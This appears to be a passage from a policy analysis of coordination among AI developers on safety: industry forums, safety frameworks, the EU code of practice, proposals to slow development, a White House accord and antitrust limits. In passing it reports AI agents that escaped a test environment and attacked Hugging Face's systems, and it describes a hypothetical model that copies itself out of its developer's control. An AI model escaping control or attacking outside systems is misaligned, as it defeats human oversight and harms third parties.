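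Governments are more willing to join an agreement that is easy to leave, but there is also less to stop them from leaving. A notice period at least gives the remaining members time to respond, which they wouldn't have if a country cheated in secret. But it helps only if governments that want to leave do so openly. Where a treaty allows withdrawal only in extraordinary circumstances, members can also dispute whether those circumstances existed. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and the UN still doesn't recognise the withdrawal as valid.

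Disagreement over which risks justify the cap can return when members discuss relaxing it. One government might have accepted the cap for fear of losing control of advanced AI, another for fear of biological weapons, and a third for fear of unemployment. All three could comply for years without settling their differences. But if researchers then found a reliable way to stop models from helping with biological weapons, the government that feared those weapons would want to raise the cap and the other two would not.

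## Coalitions of AI developers

Companies can exchange promises much faster than governments can negotiate a treaty, but they compete for the same customers, and competition law limits what rivals may agree on. Even so, the leading AI developers have joined several common efforts since 2023. Most of these developers name similar dangers, such as models that help someone build a biological weapon or that act outside their developers' control, but they disagree about whether the remedy should be a law, a joint limit or each company's own judgement.

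### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum has published guidance on testing models for dangerous capabilities and helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. In March 2025 its members agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

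A member loses little by sharing information of this kind. A prompt that gets past one company's safeguards may also work on its rivals' models, and a company that warns its rivals will want similar warnings from them later. As in the alliance model of Axelrod and colleagues, rivals find it easier to work together where they have little to lose to each other. The Forum doesn't decide whether a member may release a model, which is the decision that affects sales.

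### How far the companies' safety frameworks agree

The promises that 16 companies made in Seoul in May 2024 concern that decision. Four more companies joined later, and in 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that 12 of the 20 had published safety frameworks. The frameworks have a similar structure. The company tests a model for dangerous capabilities and, if the model crosses a threshold, has to add safeguards before going further.

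OpenAI and Meta set different thresholds, though, so they could act differently even if they agreed on every test result. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, a model reached the threshold if it would give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta's framework of February 2025 reserved its most serious category for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. Suppose a new model could teach a novice to make a dangerous toxin, but so could two older models that anyone can download. The new model would reach OpenAI's threshold but probably not Meta's top one, because an attacker could use the older models instead.

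Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the larger gap is in how companies would respond if prevention failed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have internal triggers for stricter safeguards, but no shared plan for an emergency. One of Mengesha's examples is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but can't improve itself. The companies' safety frameworks don't specify who would then warn whom, or whether other developers would suspend similar models.

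The paper is a conceptual argument, not a systematic comparison of thresholds, and part of it is out of date. Mengesha says the frameworks firmly commit developers to halt if safeguards are missing. But since February 2026, Anthropic no longer pledges to pause in that situation if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Mengesha also notes that Anthropic can lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them. Under such a clause, one company's failure to adopt safeguards can lead to weaker requirements at others.

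Uncertainty about the threshold for disaster can also undermine cooperation. Mengesha cites experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg in which players could avert a shared disaster if together they contributed enough money. Contributions collapsed when the players didn't know how much was enough.

Developers who agree that a danger exists may do little about it if nobody knows where it begins. In an invented example, ten companies can each spend 1 on safety, and a disaster will cost each of them 3 unless their total spending reaches a threshold. If everyone knows that the threshold is 10 and the other nine pay, the tenth company's contribution is decisive, so it pays 1 to avoid losing 3. If the threshold is instead equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 20, one more contribution cuts the chance of disaster by only 5 percentage points. That is worth 0.15 to the company that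 pays and 1.5 to all ten together, so each company would rather keep its money even though the group would gain if it paid.

Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a registry of emergency scenarios. Developers, cloud providers and infrastructure operators would file plans stating what they would do in each scenario and what would trigger that response. They wouldn't have to agree on how likely a disaster was or choose the same response, so the registry suits actors who disagree about remedies. Mengesha acknowledges that a company could file an impressive plan it didn't intend to follow. To deter this, companies might have to post a bond that they would forfeit if they failed to act, but many would probably refuse to join on those terms.

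### Who accepted the EU's code

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that offers developers a common way, though not the only one, to meet those duties. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all these developers, while its third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to developers of the most capable models.

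Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed only the safety chapter. It said it supported AI safety but that the copyright rules were an overreach and other parts would harm innovation.

xAI's objections had little to do with catastrophic risk, so it helped that the code came in separate chapters. If the Commission had insisted on all or nothing, a dispute about copyright might have cost it a signature on safety. The safety chapter also leaves a good deal open. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. But each company sets its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable, much as it would under ISO/IEC 42001.

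Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaking the AI Act, not the code, so Meta can be fined even though it refused to sign. By refusing, it gave up a recognised way to show that it complies, and it must now do so by other means. xAI must do the same for the rules on transparency and copyright. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line with the Act. After four months of enforcement powers, it is too early to tell whether signatories behave better than Meta does.

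### The argument over pace

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed. That month about 1,200 AI agents escaped their test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, cited this incident as one of two reasons to slow down. The other was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI, and which he believed had sped up progress drastically since the summer. He proposed three steps:

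- Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, with access like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the call, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), and Musk suggested that rival companies test one another's models before release. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, also promised to let independent evaluators in.

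Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that companies already had strong incentives to move at a safe pace without coordinating. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, took a similar position. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes him as saying that a company that isn't confident in a product's safety shouldn't release it.

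This disagreement about remedies is also a disagreement about what causes the danger. In the earlier example of a costly safety test, each firm gains 1 by skipping the test while the other runs it. Amodei thinks competition creates this kind of temptation. Zuckerberg's argument implies that customers, courts and the press already punish an unsafe company by more than 1, so each firm would run the test anyway.

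Events since July give each side some support. OpenAI paused part of its training after the Hugging Face attack and later cancelled a model release over safety concerns, without any agreement to do so. But it acted after its agents had broken into other people's systems. Hugging Face was the victim, not a customer that could take its business elsewhere, and the market punishes a company least for harming outsiders.

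A limit on pace would also be hard to check. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. Evaluators inside the company could tell the difference, which is why Amodei's second step depends so heavily on his first.

### What six companies signed at the White House

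On 29 September, Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company is to monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the whole system.

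None of the four layers limits the pace of development. The accord, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, begins from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This is close to Huang's position. The accord also includes outside evaluation, which Amodei wanted. Zuckerberg called it "a significant positive step".

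| Company | In the Frontier Model Forum by 2024 | EU code in 2025 | Position on a coordinated slowdown | Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Signed | Proposed it | Signed |
| OpenAI | Yes | Signed | Endorsed it | Signed |
| Google | Yes | Signed | Endorsed it | Signed |
| Meta | Yes | Refused | Thought it unnecessary | Signed |
| xAI | No | Safety chapter only | Endorsed it | Signed |
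| Nvidia | No | Not among the first signatories | Left safety to each company | Signed |

The accord is the only one of these efforts that all six companies supported, and it is the least specific. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not set a common auditor or a single testing method. Each company could therefore hire a different auditor, who used different tests, and still claim to have met its commitments.

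### What the companies have carried out

Anthropic gave METR access on 15 October, 33 days after Amodei's essay. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR can challenge these redactions in public without revealing the removed material.

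Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval before publishing. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in that tier. According to the same report, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Evaluators may need some of those secrets to judge a model's risks.

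An evaluator's independence also depends on who pays it. Accenture, the consulting firm, will also evaluate Anthropic's models, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic pays Accenture but concedes that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). An evaluator that depends on one client's fees has a reason to avoid upsetting that client. If all the developers paid into a common fund and somebody else assigned the evaluators, no single company could dismiss an evaluator that criticized it.

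The other signatories had made less visible progress by early December. On 3 December they met American officials and set themselves deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026 they are to form internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they will introduce their controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance. The deadline for hiring auditors implies that at least some of the companies still had none under the accord two months after signing.

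Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have a more ambitious plan, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed in September that the three were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. That could fill the largest gap in the accord. The three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and it appears not to have launched by early December.

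The AI companies modeled the new body on FINRA, the industry body that regulates American brokerage firms. But federal law requires most brokers to belong to FINRA, which is overseen by a government agency, and a firm that FINRA expels loses much of its business. The AI companies first wanted federal oversight too, but settled on a plan without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. A developer that disliked the new body's decisions could apparently leave.

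### What rivals may agree on

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as price-fixing, as illegal regardless of the justification. They judge most others by the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares AI safety work with sharing information about cyberattacks, which American antitrust enforcers said in 2014 was unlikely to raise concerns if companies designed it properly. Based on its account, the subjects that developers might discuss can be sorted roughly as follows.

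| Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|
| Signs of an attack and ways to stop it | When to release a model |
| Flaws in a model's safeguards | How much to invest in training |
| Reports of incidents and misuse | How fast to improve capabilities |
| Joint testing | Conditions for deploying a model |

The Frontier Model Forum already does most of what is in the lower-risk column. Amodei's second step belongs in the other column, since a joint limit on progress restricts what companies can sell. Mengesha's registry might belong in both, because a developer's emergency plan could reveal when it would withhold a product. A public authority that kept the plans from rivals would reduce this problem but would also make it harder for companies to learn from one another.

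A safety motive may not be a defence under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers prohibited its members from competing on price, on the grounds that cheap engineering would be unsafe. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected that argument because competitors can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition is harmful. An agreement among AI developers to slow down because racing is dangerous seems to rest on a similar argument.

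AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, replied that regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption too, though many wanted the agencies to publish guidance. The Chamber represents businesses and doesn't name the experts. However, Ferguson's predecessor, Lina Khan, also saw no need for special treatment, and she has little in common with the Chamber politically.

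Guidance would not fully protect the companies, because it doesn't bind private plaintiffs, who can recover three times their losses if they win. Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company for allegedly agreeing to slow AI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they based their complaint on public statements, including Amodei's statement that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The claims are unproven, but the prospect of many more lawsuits could make companies cautious about even harmless cooperation.

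Each company may still slow down on its own, including after seeing a rival do so. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators is an example of companies taking the same step without necessarily agreeing to do so. This works less well for limits that reduce sales, because each company wants some assurance beforehand that the others will follow.

### Lobbying together and against each other

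American law generally lets competitors lobby a legislature together for a rule that they could not lawfully agree on among themselves.

OpenAI and Anthropic both backed two California bills on outside checks. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection in court. AB 1405 would create a register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct. Both companies already worked with outside evaluators, so neither bill required much that was new from them. The legal protection in SB 813 would also have given developers a reason to undergo costly testing.

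OpenAI and Anthropic have disagreed over binding duties. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm, and argued that such rules should be federal. Anthropic, after winning amendments, concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed the bill. A year later Anthropic endorsed the narrower bill that became California's law on safety frameworks. OpenAI, which had signed the EU's code and had a testing agreement with the federal government, asked the governor to treat companies that had done either as compliant.

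Their disagreement has since reached elections. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, used his own money, not the company's, to help fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state laws on AI. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports regulation. Leading the Future campaigned against Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law on frontier models, and a group linked to Public First Action supported him. Throughout this time, the two companies were sharing information about threats via the Frontier Model Forum.

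Companies that ask for regulation often ask for rules that they already meet, as DuPont did over CFCs. Such rules cost them little but may burden their competitors heavily. For example, a $10 million annual audit would cost 0.1% of revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion a year, and 20% for one that takes in $50 million. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's proposals would strangle new companies in this way. A rule that covered only models above a high threshold would spare most small developers, but the companies that helped write it would still have shaped it around their own practices.

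### Whether companies can govern themselves

Private arrangements have some advantages, including speed. METR was inside Anthropic about a month after Amodei's essay, whereas JTC 21 has been working on European standards for years. Developers also know things about their models that officials don't. And companies that would fight a law may still sign a voluntary text, as Zuckerberg's signature on the accord shows.

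Amodei also believes that good practices spread through competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that recruits often join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He has an interest in this account and offers no figures, but the mechanism is plausible when skilled researchers are scarce. It would do less to spread safeguards that recruits can't see.

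The accord's most serious weakness is that a company can ignore it without breaking a law or paying a fine. The newest example is even looser. On 4 December, King Charles III hosted AI executives in London for the launch of ten principles, which include keeping humans in control. They also state that red lines on biological weapons and self-replicating AI should require international agreement. The companies helped to draft the principles, but Freedom Bunker's *'Little Time To Lose'* (2026) reports that none formally signed them and that nobody has to report on compliance. Companies can use such a text to support a treaty without accepting any limit until governments agree on one.

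Self-regulation can also take the place of legislation. Trump, who had resisted calls for new rules, described the accord as a way for companies to police themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed slowing it. Amodei could still be right about the danger, but his company's lead is a good reason for someone else to set the limit.

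By November Amodei was asking for legislation himself. He outlined five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing more generally. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate, so a law modelled on them would not satisfy every critic, but it would bind companies that refuse to adopt them voluntarily. It would also largely remove the antitrust problem, since developers that obey a legal limit don't have to agree on one with their rivals.
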